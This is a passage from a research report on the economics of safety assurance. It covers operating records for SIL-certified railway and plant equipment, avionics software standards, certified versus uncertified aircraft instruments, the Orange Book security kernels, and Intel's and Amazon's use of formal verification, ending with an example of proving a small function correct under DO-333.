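The experts whom Guerra and colleagues consulted generally preferred certified products, even where the regulator gave the certificate no formal weight. One reason was that manufacturers of certified products usually provided the safety manual and sometimes other reports. Buyers were willing to pay for certification, but they wanted the documents largely to satisfy their own regulators.

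Purchases by some Finnish plants come closer to being voluntary. These plants bought SIL-certified equipment for jobs with no safety classification, and only years later considered it for safety work. They may have valued its quality, wanted operating experience with a product they hoped to qualify later, or bought the certified version because it was the one available.

Neither Guerra and colleagues nor the American Nuclear Society compares the prices of nuclear-grade and industrial versions of the same device. Such a comparison would help, but any premium it showed would mostly be compliance spending, because a plant cannot use the cheaper version for a safety function unless someone has qualified it.

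### Whether purchases will follow

Limerick's approval has changed the likely cost of an upgrade more than any other recent development. According to NRC (2026), Limerick is the first operating plant allowed to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one, and the approval "paves the way" for others. The agency is also streamlining its work under recent executive orders and the federal ADVANCE Act. Limerick's owner agreed to share engineering documents with other plants, so the owner of a similar reactor could start from those and work out only the differences.

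This is a useful test of demand. If uncertainty was the main obstacle, other owners should now apply without a $50 million grant. The results will take time, because an owner who applied the day after Limerick's approval and waited just as long would get a decision in early 2029.

A rise in orders for digital control systems would not necessarily mean that plant owners value safety more than before, because running a reactor has also become more attractive. In October 2026 the Department of Energy offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion, largely to increase the output of eight plants by 1.1 gigawatts (Patel, 2026, *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan for 1.1 GW of Nuclear*). The more electricity a plant sells and the longer it is expected to run, the more its owner loses when an old control system breaks down.

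## Operating records: whether higher levels deliver more safety

The business case for Limerick put no value on extra safety, and its analysts would have struggled to estimate one. To price a higher integrity level, a buyer needs to know how many dangerous failures it prevents. Finding that out requires comparing products built to different levels over enough years of service for some to fail. Field studies of railway signalling and process-plant controllers have counted the years of service but have not compared products built to different levels.

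### Railway signalling at SIL 4

SIL 4 allows between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion hours. When the railway standards were new, only expert opinion supported the belief that their methods would keep design mistakes this rare. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, tried to check that belief against experience.

Few manufacturers publish how many SIL 4 units they have in service, so the count covers only four makes of interlocking and the onboard computers of the European Train Control System (ETCS).

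| Equipment | Units | Counted from | Hours of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETCS onboard computers | 12,950 vehicles | 2010 | 300 million |
| Solid State Interlocking | 750 | 1985 | 150 million |
| Westrace | 1,200 | 1994 | 150 million |
| LockTrac L90 | 400 (inferred from 20,000 signals) | 1989 | 60 million |
| Elektra | 310 | 1989 | 50 million |

For each interlocking, Short assumed that the number in service grew steadily until the date of the source and then stopped growing. For ETCS, Short kept only a third of the hours, because trains do not run all day and the source counted vehicles under contract.

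Some of these interlockings are older than the European standards. Short includes them on the grounds that the standards mostly codified what good signalling engineers already did. If so, railways were buying much of this rigour before the standards required it. That is some evidence of demand, though British Rail, which developed Solid State Interlocking, was state-owned and had more than profit to consider.

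Short counted no accidents caused by an unsafe failure of a SIL 4 signalling system, reasoning that any such accident would have become public. Since a clean record doesn't prove a rate of zero, Short calculated the rate as if there had been one accident. That gives one accident in 710 million hours, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. This figure is not very cautious, since the 95% upper limit is three times as high.

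The SIL 4 target concerns unsafe failures, most of which hurt nobody. For example, a signal may wrongly show green when no other train is near. To estimate how many unsafe failures occur for each accident, Short used British figures for trains that passed red signals. Between 1992 and 2001, just over 200 of these incidents a year could have caused an accident, and four did over the whole period, or about one in 500. At that ratio, one accident in 710 million hours implies 500 unsafe failures, or 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which falls in the SIL 2 band. Using the 95% limit, the rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1.

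The estimate is high mainly because Short could count so little of the equipment, so it doesn't show that SIL 4 equipment performs like SIL 2. Railways also use many axle counters, which detect trains, and many remote units, which connect an interlocking to its signals. If there are 25 of each for every interlocking, and twice as many interlockings as Short could trace, the total rises to about 42 billion hours and the estimate falls to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, at the edge of SIL 4, though Short calls this speculation.

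The true rate could be lower still. Short had first-hand accounts of three unsafe failures, one of them in testing before the equipment entered service. If the other two were the only ones in the 710 million hours, the rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, well within SIL 4. There were probably more, because a signal that briefly shows the wrong colour with nobody watching leaves no trace. Suppliers and railways keep failure records that would narrow the range, but they rarely publish them. A large buyer such as Network Rail may therefore know much more than outsiders about how often SIL 4 equipment fails unsafely.

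Even an exact figure for SIL 4 would not show how much safer SIL 4 systems are than SIL 3 systems. Short notes that EN 50128 sets the same software methods for both levels, so for software the difference may be small.

### Certified controllers in process plants

In a chemical plant, a small computer called a logic solver reads the sensors and shuts the process down when necessary. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, collected field records of logic solvers with SIL certificates. The Nuclear Energy Institute's draft *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021) reports more than 1.6 billion operating hours for products with software developed to SIL 3. Gibson's *Risk Informed Design* (2022) gives more than 2 billion. Both report no common-cause failure of the platform software.

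The arithmetic used for the railways puts the 95% limit for this kind of failure at about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, given 1.6 billion hours without one. But a logic solver rarely has to act, and a mistake in its shutdown logic can stay hidden until it does. If each unit had one real demand a year, the record would contain about 180,000 demands, and the limit would be one failure in about 60,000 demands. That is still better than the SIL 3 requirement of at most one failure in 1,000 demands.

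The result covers the platform, which is the hardware and general-purpose software that the manufacturer sells to all its customers. Each plant's engineers then add application software, such as the rule that shuts down a particular reactor at a particular pressure. The Nuclear Energy Institute extends the finding to application software, but that is an extrapolation, because thousands of plants use the same platform and perhaps only one runs a given application.

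The research also compared the failure rates on the certificates with those in the field. Andrew Nack, presenting for the Nuclear Energy Institute to an NRC advisory subcommittee, said that the products failed less often than certified, with one exception. In that case the manufacturer used the data to find a fault in its production process, and fixing it brought the failure rate back to the expected level.

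A member of the subcommittee asked for the same figures for uncertified products. Nack had none, because the researchers had set out to learn whether nuclear plants could rely on the certificates. Another member, Vicki Bier, said that uncertified equipment is not necessarily less reliable, but there is less assurance that it will stay reliable. A buyer deciding whether to pay for a certificate needs figures for both kinds of product, because if uncertified logic solvers have an equally clean record, the certificate has added confidence but perhaps no safety.

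The certificate's reliability also depends on how well the certifier is checked. In 2019, NRC staff watched an accreditation audit of exida, the main American certifier. They found the audit thorough on management but weak on the technical requirements of IEC 61508, though they thought exida's own work was very thorough. The accreditation body later strengthened its checklist.

Nuclear plants offer less evidence. Azarm and Khericha (2020), in *Assessment of Technical Feasibility of Risk-Informed Approaches*, found that other industries use reliability data for SIL-certified equipment directly in their risk models, but that data on common-cause failures in digital nuclear systems were limited or lacking. Six years later, the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* still treated its review of plant event records as a first step towards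 reliability estimates. It also cites earlier research in which hidden software flaws were often unreported or misdiagnosed, so a low number of recorded software failures may partly reflect poor reporting.

### Avionics software

*Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the FAA, looked for cheaper ways to assure aircraft software without making it less safe. It reviewed standards for general software, NASA projects and medical devices and found no better alternative to DO-178B. It concluded that avionics software is "relatively free from errors, albeit quite expensive".

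Part of their evidence was an online poll, which drew 64 usable replies from 490 invitations, 90% of them from people with aviation experience. Of these respondents, 83% thought their company's assurance standard was effective in guiding the development of safe software, 57% said the assurance process reduced errors, and almost half said it increased cost. Because the replies were few and came mostly from people who work with the standard for a living, the poll is evidence of little more than professional opinion.

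At a NASA workshop in 2013, the computer scientist John Rushby pointed out that every software incident reported in commercial avionics until then had come from wrong requirements for individual components. The components met those requirements, but together they did not do what the larger system needed.

This is a good result for DO-178B and DO-178C, whose main purpose is to make software match its requirements, but it is less encouraging for anyone paying extra for Level A. Much of what Level A adds to Level B, including modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) and more independent checking, is meant to find mismatches between code and requirements. If Level B already removes nearly all of those, the extra work can prevent little more. But the extra work may also be why the most critical software has had no such incidents. Heimdahl and colleagues were unsure whether the benefits of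 MC/DC justify its cost, partly because a contractor can arrange the code so that weak tests satisfy MC/DC. They recommended keeping it until someone finds a better method.

A maker might prevent more accidents by spending the money on requirements. Heimdahl and colleagues analysed a flight guidance system with STPA, Leveson's method for finding unsafe interactions between parts of a system. STPA revealed three times as many safety problems in the requirements as a fault tree did.

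Counting the defects left in finished Level A and Level B software could show what the extra work for Level A achieves. Researchers would need companies to share confidential records, and they would have to allow for Level A software performing harder functions and being checked more thoroughly for faults. Graydon and Holloway describe these obstacles in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, which followed a 2014 workshop on how to test whether safety standards work. They see little compelling evidence that the standards do. Aviation's safety record is excellent, but that might be because its developers are careful, not because they follow the standards. Several workshop participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe systems if the standards disappeared. If they are right, those teams' companies would pay for much of the assurance without being required to, and the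 rules mainly affect other teams.

### The 2007 dispute over process rules

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, had already questioned this kind of assurance in *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* (2007). It argued that a good process and good test results are not enough to show that software is dependable. Developers should state the properties that matter, for example that reverse thrust never engages in flight, and give evidence for each one. Tests count only if developers can connect them explicitly to the property, and analysis will probably have to fill the remaining gap. The council recommended formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind formal verification, as one way to provide such evidence. It suggested that much of the benefit of DO-178B might come from the safety culture its strict rules encourage. It also thought that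 nobody should regard software as dependable if the seller disclaims all responsibility for failures.

Heimdahl and colleagues rejected most of this. They said that a standard reflects an industry's safety culture and does not create it. The council had offered no cost data for formal methods, and in experiments by Leveson and her students, formal specifications had proved harder to read and more prone to error. Reviews in which engineers walk through the code together find roughly 70–80% of errors, yet the council had not discussed them. (The same FAA study later reported that Airbus and Dassault had saved money with formal verification, which weakens its objection on cost.)

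Their main complaint was that testing and formal methods both compare code with requirements, and so miss the mistakes that cause accidents. Their example was the crash of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw. The engineers had rightly wanted to prevent reverse thrust in flight, but the conditions they chose also delayed it on a real landing. The council said the software's specification had failed to reflect the system's requirements. Heimdahl and colleagues replied that the requirements themselves were wrong, so software that met them would still have been unsafe.

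Their argument about requirements is stronger, and it applies equally to a guaranteed-safe AI system with a faulty specification. But they do not show that DO-178B causes the good record, which was the council's point about evidence, and they agree that the industry needs more data on software failures. Rushby takes a position between the two in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, arguing that standards contain much accumulated experience and set a solid "floor" for safety, but change slowly and can hold back new methods of assurance.

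### Why testing cannot settle it

Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, explain why a buyer who distrusts process evidence for the most critical software cannot rely on testing instead.

Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for a laboratory running 1,000 copies of the system day and night. One failure during the test would raise that to 540 years. Repairing the fault would not help, because the repaired program is a new program and the earlier hours no longer count in full. Simulating the 1,000 copies at 100 times normal speed could cut the 340 years to about three and a half, but the result would depend on how well the simulator imitates the real world.

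Littlewood and Strigini looked at what a clean record allows a tester to predict. Suppose the tester begins with no opinion about the failure rate, treating every value as equally likely, and then sees *T* hours without a failure. The chance of another *t* hours without one is

*T* / (*T* + *t*).

Without some prior reason to think the software is good, a year of operation without failures gives only a 50% chance that the next year will also be free of failures. For a 90% chance that a fleet will fly 100 million hours without a failure, the tester would first need 900 million failure-free hours. Better odds require a prior reason to trust the software, which evidence of disciplined work is supposed to provide.

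Aircraft in service accumulate hours faster than a laboratory does. In two years, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could confirm a rate of one failure per 10 million hours. Consistent with this, a 1996 study by Shooman, which Short cites, found evidence of lower failure rates in FAA records on software that could contribute to a catastrophe. The same fleet would need 200 years to confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours, which is 100 times lower. Hilderman gives roughly that difference between Level B and Level A systems.

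Few programs stay the same for that long, and their surroundings change too. Heimdahl and colleagues describe a fault in the Mars rovers' flash memory caused by a small change to an operating system that hundreds of other systems had used successfully. They add that reused software played a central part in most software-related spacecraft accidents.

### What a guarantee would add to a good record

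Level A and SIL 4 products come without a proved limit on harm, so spending on them is only indirect evidence of what buyers would pay for such a limit. Buyers might pay a great deal, because the existing evidence leaves open how much harm the products could cause, or little, because the products already seem safe enough.

The railway in the earlier example might run 100 controllers for 25 years, or 22 million hours in all. Suppose it is 90% sure that they fail unsafely once in a billion hours, and sees a 10% chance that the rate is 100 times worse. In the bad case, it should expect about 2.2 unsafe failures instead of 0.02. With one accident for every 500 failures and a loss of £1 billion per accident, the bad case would cost society an extra £4.3 million on average. Because the bad case has only a 10% chance, a guarantee ruling it out could be worth at most £430,000 in prevented accidents,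 or £4,300 per controller. The railway bears only a fifth of the loss, so it would pay less than £900 per controller.

An AI controller would have no comparable record. If the railway estimated a 10% chance of one unsafe failure in 100,000 hours, the same calculation would make the guarantee worth about £440,000 per controller to society and £88,000 to the railway. The railway would probably notice some of the failures and withdraw the controllers, which would lower both figures. It could still rationally pay far more for a guarantee on the AI than on the conventional controller, even though a failure of either would do the same damage.

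## Choices made where certification is optional

The railway's £88,000 is hypothetical, but some buyers have been free to refuse assurance. Many owners of small aircraft and most computer buyers declined to pay extra for it. Intel and Amazon paid for mathematical proof though no regulator required it. They would have borne much of the loss from a failure themselves, and they could also use the proofs to save money.

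### One instrument at two prices

In the United States, owners of factory-built aircraft generally have to fit approved instruments, but owners of amateur-built aircraft, which the FAA classes as experimental, may fit uncertified ones. Garmin sells the G5, a small electronic display of an aircraft's pitch and bank, to both groups. It introduced the uncertified version in July 2016, according to *Low Cost, Garmin G5 Electronic Flight Instrument*, and later offered one for certified aircraft.

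| | Uncertified | Certified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $1,200 | $2,149 | $949 (79%) |
| Later price from one retailer | $1,755 | $2,825 | $1,070 (61%) |
| Later price, with a battery and installation kit added to the uncertified unit | about $1,990 | $2,825 | about $835 (42%) |

The launch prices come from Aviation Consumer's *Garmin G5 EFIS* and Kitplanes, a magazine for amateur builders. The later prices come from eshop.aero's *Garmin G5 EFIS Experimental Unit Only* and *G5 Electronic Flight Instrument for Certificated Aircraft*, which lists versions for up to $3,795.

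The certified G5 comes with a backup battery, while the cheaper listing is for the unit alone. The last row corrects for this with list prices from manuals.plus' *Experimental Solutions Pricing Worksheet*, and is approximate because that Garmin price sheet is undated. Roger Wilco Aviation Services' *Garmin G5 Electronic Flight Instrument for Experimental/LSA Aircraft* gives Garmin's list price for the uncertified version as $1,850, which would narrow the gap to about $740.

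Even the corrected gap depends on more than the cost of the assurance. Garmin has to recover what it spent on approval from sales of the certified version, so the amount this adds to each instrument depends on how many it sells, as with nuclear sensors. The higher price also buys permission to install the G5 in more than 600 aircraft models, as Kitplanes reported, which simplifies approval of each installation. Owners of certified aircraft cannot install the cheaper version instead, so Garmin can charge them more if competition allows.

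Amateur builders can buy the G5 with or without certification, and those who choose the uncertified version value the certificate at less than about $800. They usually fly their own aircraft and would die in a crash themselves, so their choice has little to do with losses to strangers. The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at $14.2 million. At that value, the certificate is worth $800 if it lowers the pilot's risk of death by one in 17,750 over the life of the instrument. Builders who decline it either expect a smaller benefit or put a lower dollar value on their own safety than the department does.

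Builders who buy the uncertified version of an instrument may also get much of the benefit of certification, a carefully checked design, without paying for it. Garmin's vice president of aviation sales said that the company initially developed the G5 for experimental aircraft. If the later approval work uncovered a fault in the design, Garmin would probably have corrected it in both the certified and experimental versions.

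Makers evidently expected owners of certified aircraft to want uncertified instruments too. Aviation Consumer reported that within a week of the G5's introduction, the rival maker Dynon announced approval to install one of its uncertified displays in certified aircraft.

### When the FAA made approval easier

The FAA has loosened its requirements for small aircraft several times. In 2004 it created a light-sport category in which manufacturers could certify aircraft to consensus standards from ASTM, a private standards body. The FAA (2022) says advances in those aircraft and their avionics helped drive later reforms.

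In one reform, the FAA simplified design approval in 2014 for angle-of-attack indicators, which show the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The indicators have since become increasingly popular on small aircraft, which the FAA (2022) says is "mainly due to" the policy. It adds that owners now have more affordable options for older aircraft. The agency is judging its own policy and gives no sales figures, but its explanation is plausible.

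Suppose an indicator costs $2,000 with full approval and $500 with simplified approval, and an owner thinks a fully approved one would be worth $1,000. Under the old rule the owner buys nothing, but under the new rule the owner can pay $500 for an indicator worth $900 to them, even if the lighter checks reduce its value by 10%. A strict assurance requirement can therefore leave owners less safe when they want safety equipment but will not pay for the fullest evidence that it works.

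In July 2016 the FAA extended the approach to other equipment that improves safety but is not required. AVweb's *FAA Eases Safety Gear Approvals* lists traffic and terrain warnings, attitude indicators and autopilots as covered. Approval covers the equipment but not its installation, so a major modification may still need separate certification. The stated aim, according to the National Archives' *Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)*, was to standardise approval without bypassing certification or reducing oversight.

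The FAA's *Performance-Based Aircraft Certification Takes Off!* (Croft, 2019) describes how Rosen Sunvisor Systems used the new policy when it developed a visor for the Piper Navajo. Rosen already made certified visors for most American light aircraft and every Boeing airliner, so it knew how to obtain full certification, but it chose the easier route once it could. A maker might be more cautious with a product whose failure could kill, such as a flight control computer.

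### Optional equipment on the Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines face similar choices when they order aircraft. The angle-of-attack indicator on the 737 MAX was an optional extra that airlines paid for. Boeing had offered it on the previous 737 model since 1999, after two customers asked for it. The House Transportation Committee investigated the MAX after two fatal crashes and found that fewer than 20% of those delivered before the first crash had the indicator.

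A related warning, the angle-of-attack disagree alert, was standard. It warns pilots when the sensors on the two sides of the aircraft disagree, which usually means that one has failed. Boeing had made it standard on the older model in 2006 at a customer's request, although FAA rules did not require it. So at least one airline had wanted more safety information than the rules required.

However, the alert did not work on most MAXs. In 2015 the supplier changed the software to stop the alert from appearing when a sensor's data was invalid. The change also limited the alert to aircraft with the optional indicator. Boeing accepted the change without noticing this effect, discovered it in August 2017 and postponed the correction until 2020. It told neither the airlines nor the FAA. By October 2018, when a Lion Air MAX crashed and killed 189 people, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which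 the alert did not work.

Low sales of the indicator are therefore poor evidence of what airlines would pay for safety. An airline that declined it thought it was giving up only a dial, but it also lost an alert that the aircraft's manuals described as present. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the alert was not critical to safety, so even a well-informed airline might have valued it little. But both MAX crashes involved faulty angle-of-attack data, and Indonesian investigators concluded that the missing alert made the Lion Air crew less aware of their situation.

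The airlines were also choosing features. None could buy the same alert with stronger evidence that its software worked, which is the assurance that would have mattered here.

### What a crash costs an airline

If passengers avoided unsafe airlines, the airlines would have a commercial reason to buy more assurance than the rules require. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, tested whether passengers did so by comparing demand after crashes with the demand expected without them. Insurance covers most of an airline's direct accident costs but not the loss of customers, so lost demand was the obvious commercial incentive for safety.

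They found little or no effect before the US government deregulated airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the average loss was also small, at about $4.5 million. Even tripled to allow roughly for inflation, that is less than a tenth of the $142 million that a US government appraisal would assign to ten deaths today.

Passengers' indifference may be reasonable. A single crash is weak evidence of an airline's future risk, especially if the cause was a fault in an aircraft that its competitors also fly. Insurers could provide some of the incentive that passengers don't by charging careless airlines more. The share price would reflect any higher premiums that investors expected, so the small fall suggests that they expected the airline to lose little from either higher premiums or losing passengers.

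The economist Ian Savage observes that safety is arguably the most important quality of air travel, yet airlines seldom compete on it openly. If passengers could judge safety, he would expect airlines to offer different levels of it, as they do with legroom. An airline that bought better-assured software would have trouble charging higher fares for it.

### Certified devices in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants buy many devices with SIL certificates, although IEC 61508 is voluntary. Under their own standard, IEC 61511, an owner can instead justify a sensor or valve by its record in similar service, known as prior use, rather than by the maker's compliance with IEC 61508. Buying a certified device is therefore often a choice, but regulators influence it. American owners of highly hazardous processes must document that their equipment follows recognised and generally accepted good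 engineering practice, and British inspectors also expect established good practice. An owner who buys the certified device has less to explain to an inspector, or to a court or insurer after an accident.

Owners also have a good deal to lose themselves. An explosion can destroy the plant, and a faulty sensor can stop production when nothing is wrong. A certificate can save money in ordinary operation too, because of how engineers calculate the risk that a safety device has failed unnoticed. If dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test occur at a rate λ per hour, and technicians test the device every *T* hours, the average probability that it will not work when needed is about

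λ*T* / 2.

With one hidden failure per million hours and one test a year, a sensor's average probability of failing on demand is 0.0044, which is within SIL 2. If the certificate supports a failure rate half as high, technicians can test every two years and get the same result. At £300 a test, that saves a plant with 500 sensors £75,000 a year. If the certificate adds £200 to the price of each sensor, as in the earlier example, the plant pays an extra £100,000 and recovers it in 16 months.

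The owner could try to establish the lower rate from its own records. This would take about 6 million failure-free hours by the rule used earlier, which a plant with 500 sensors would accumulate in under a year and a half and a plant with 20 sensors in 34 years. Small plants have little operating data of their own to use instead of a certificate, so they should value one more per device.

The £200 premium is only illustrative, and even the actual premium alone would not be enough to tell whether a purchase served the owner's interests or the regulator's. Purchases for jobs that protect only production would be better evidence, because safety inspectors have no reason to ask about them. The nearest example is the Finnish nuclear plants that bought certified equipment for unclassified jobs, but their motives are also uncertain.

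### Digital's cancelled security kernel

In the 1980s the US government tried to create a market for highly assured computers. It wanted machines on which people with different security clearances could work without secrets leaking between them. In 1983 it published the Orange Book, a set of criteria that graded products from C1 up to A1. To reach A1, a maker had to use formal methods to show that the system's design satisfied a mathematical model of security. The maker did not have to prove that the code matched the design.

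Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, began planning an A1 security kernel for its VAX machines in 1981. The kernel was a small core program that controlled every user's access to data. It grew to almost 50,000 executable statements, and its developers were confident that it could earn the A1 grade. Customers were testing it by late 1989, but Digital cancelled it in 1990. Lipner (2015), the manager who made that decision, recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the market was too small.

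The product had weaknesses besides its price. It lacked support for Ethernet networks, ran on ageing hardware and was designed for many people to share one computer, while customers were moving to individual workstations. Export controls would have blocked many foreign sales. Some of these weaknesses resulted partly from the assurance work, because long development and evaluation had helped to make the product outdated.

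Honeywell's experience shows the value of the proof more clearly, because A1 and B3, the next grade down, call for essentially the same security functions, and A1 mainly adds formal evidence about the design. Honeywell had built the first computer to reach A1 and sold fewer than 30. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that offering A1 instead of B3 would gain at most 5% more customers, so Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for B3.

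Lipner's counts of completed evaluations show a similar lack of demand at the top.

| Grade | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|
| A1 | 4 |
| B3 | 5 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B1 | 28 |
| C2 | 32 |
| C1 | 1 |

The government created much of the demand for the C2 security grade. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. There were 20 evaluations in the seven years to 1990 and 56 in the next eight, and these counts include repeat evaluations of some products. For higher grades, officials sometimes asked for strong security in their tenders and then waived the requirement.

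The evidence that buyers don't want assurance is weaker for commercial customers. From B1 upwards, the Orange Book required controls designed around military clearances, which banks and other companies had no use for. A bank that cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to its accounts could not buy strong assurance without those controls. Customers who settled for lower grades may not have lost much. Lipner says that by the late 1990s independent researchers had shown that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others.

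### Intel after the division bug

In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions. Intel regarded this as "an extremely minor technical problem", according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). After weeks of criticism and mockery, the company agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips, at a cost of $475 million.

The chip used a lookup table to divide. Intel said an error in a script had left out five entries, but *Intel's $475 million error* traces the fault to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition that left out 16 entries, five of which could cause wrong answers. Formal verification is well suited to catching this kind of mistake because everyone agrees on what correct division is, so engineers can write the specification in a line or two and prove that the circuit satisfies it for every pair of numbers.

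Intel went on to use formal verification on most of its processor designs, at first mainly to supplement testing. For the Core i7, it became the primary method for checking the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out calculations, as Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification*. The engineers stopped writing tests to reach coverage targets for that part. Kaivola estimates that the work took about 20 person-years and calls the method competitive under the right circumstances.

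That effort seems cheap compared with the possible loss. *Chips with Confidence* (2016), a set of slides on Intel's formal tools, cites a 2003 estimate that a similar bug could cost $12 billion because Intel was selling many more chips. If a person-year costs $250,000, the Core i7 work cost $5 million. It would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a $12 billion loss by 0.04 percentage points, or the chance of a $475 million loss by about one point. The savings from dropping some of the tests lower the threshold further.

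Intel has kept spending money on proofs that these circuits are correct. Kaivola and Bar Kama (2022) say in *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* that symbolic simulation had been the main means of formally verifying Core execution engines for over 20 years. This technique replaces particular input values with symbols, so one simulation can cover every possible value.

Other groups at Intel needed more persuasion. *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* comes from the graphics team, which trained 85 engineers in two weeks. It says the return on formal verification had been hard to express, and people expected the work to be complex and laborious. *Maximizing Formal ROI through Accelerated IP Verification Sign-off*, by Chen, Vallabhapurapu and colleagues, reports that no bugs escaped from the blocks that engineers in the Optane memory group had approved by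 proof. It adds that the benefit to whole projects had been limited because the group had used the method on too few blocks.

Intel's case is good evidence of willingness to pay, since no safety regulator required the work. But the willingness was the chipmaker's, and it arose because customers could see the fault for themselves. Anyone with an affected chip could run one of the bad divisions and get the wrong answer, whereas airline passengers have no similar way to test a plane's avionics.

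### Amazon's proofs in the cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) explains that AWS engineers have used formal specifications and model checking since 2011 to solve design problems in critical systems. A model checker takes a mathematical description of a design and searches the states the design can reach for one that breaks a stated rule.

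Brooker and Desai say in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that formal methods find subtle bugs early and also let cautious engineers improve the performance of their designs. Engineers who modelled part of the Aurora database found a way to commit transactions in one and a half network round trips instead of two, with no loss of safety. In another project, engineers proved that faster encryption code was correct. The new code raised throughput by up to 94% on one of Amazon's processors, which matters because the company runs vast numbers of them.

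Full proof takes more work, and AWS reserves it for where a mistake would do the most harm. Brooker and Desai judge it worth the "significant investment" for critical security boundaries, such as the one between customers who share a machine. They report excellent returns on formal methods and testing together, but give no figures for the cost of the proofs. They also say the tools are hard to learn and few new graduates know how to use them.

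The most ambitious example is Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, which reached customers in June 2026. Amazon divides each physical server into virtual machines for different customers, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the engine as a small component that controls all access to customers' data. Amazon has proved that it prevents one virtual machine from reading or changing another's private data. The proof covers the core operations of starting, running and stopping a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code for the processor, work correctly. The model and proof contain 330,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*.

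Amazon advertises the proof to customers, so it presumably expects some sales from it. But the engine is always on for anyone who rents a machine with the new Graviton5 processor, so customers never choose between a proved and an unproved version. They may be paying for speed. In InfoQ's launch coverage (2026), ClickHouse reported 36% better performance than on an earlier generation, HubSpot reported database query times up to 60% shorter, and an Airbnb engineer praised the machines' speed.

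### Who loses, who can tell and who saves

| Case | Who bears the loss from a failure | Can the buyer judge the assurance? | Other gains from assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur-built aircraft | Mostly the owner and passengers | Poorly | Few |
| Airlines | Passengers, insurers and the airline | Poorly | Little effect on sales |
| Process plants | The owner, workers and neighbours | Partly, from failure data | Less testing, easier inspections |
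| VAX security kernel | The customer | Poorly | Access to a small government market |
| Intel | Intel, after customers' complaints | Customers can see a wrong answer | Less testing |
| Amazon | Amazon and its customers | Experts can examine the proof if Amazon shares it | Faster systems, possibly more sales |

People who would bear the loss from a failure don't always pay to prevent it. Amateur aircraft builders risk their own lives and can still prefer the cheaper instrument, and government agencies waived strong security for their own secrets. Intel and Amazon, unlike either group, can spread the cost of one proof over millions of chips or servers, so the cost per unit is tiny. Their engineers also know enough to judge what the proof is worth.

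The VAX kernel and Amazon's isolation engine are the most similar pair, because both are small programs that keep the users of a shared computer apart. Digital had to persuade each customer to buy a special product that lacked features its ordinary computers had. Amazon owns the servers, so it could spread the cost across them, and it supplied the proof together with a faster processor. A developer might be able to do the same if it runs guaranteed-safe AI as a large service, but it would face Digital's problem if it sold the guarantee as an expensive extra on a system less capable than its rivals.

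## Case reports of mathematical proof in certified products

Makers of aircraft, railway and nuclear software have also paid for mathematical proof, but unlike Intel and Amazon, they need certification whether or not they use it. A maker may choose a proof because it costs less than the tests it replaces, or because the regulator will not approve the product without one. A maker could have either reason without being willing to pay for extra safety.

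### How DO-333 lets proof replace tests

Until 2011, an aircraft company that wanted to replace tests with formal verification had to persuade the authorities to accept it as an alternative to the usual methods. DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 removed that obstacle. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides, lists likely reasons why the industry began work on the supplement, including Airbus's experience with proof, other suppliers' investment in research, and growing discomfort about the limits of testing as aircraft software became more complex.

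A proof usually covers one small function at a time. Suppose an aircraft has two altimeters, and a function returns the average of their readings. The engineer writes a contract for the function, consisting of a precondition that the inputs must satisfy and a postcondition that the result must satisfy when the precondition holds.

- Precondition: both readings are whole numbers from 0 to 60,000 feet.
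- Postcondition: the result is no lower than the lower reading and no higher than the higher one.

The obvious program adds the readings and halves the sum. On a 16-bit processor, whole numbers stop at 65,535 and start again from zero, so two readings of 40,000 feet add up to 14,464 and the function returns 7,232 feet. A tester who tried only altitudes below 32,000 feet would see nothing wrong, and trying every pair of readings would take 3.6 billion tests. A proof tool would fail to prove the postcondition, and the engineer would then look for the reason.

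The engineer can fix the program by calculating

*low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2.

The difference between the readings is at most 60,000, so it fits. Half of the difference, rounded down, is at least zero and at most the whole difference. Adding this half to the lower reading therefore gives a result between the two readings for every pair that the precondition allows.

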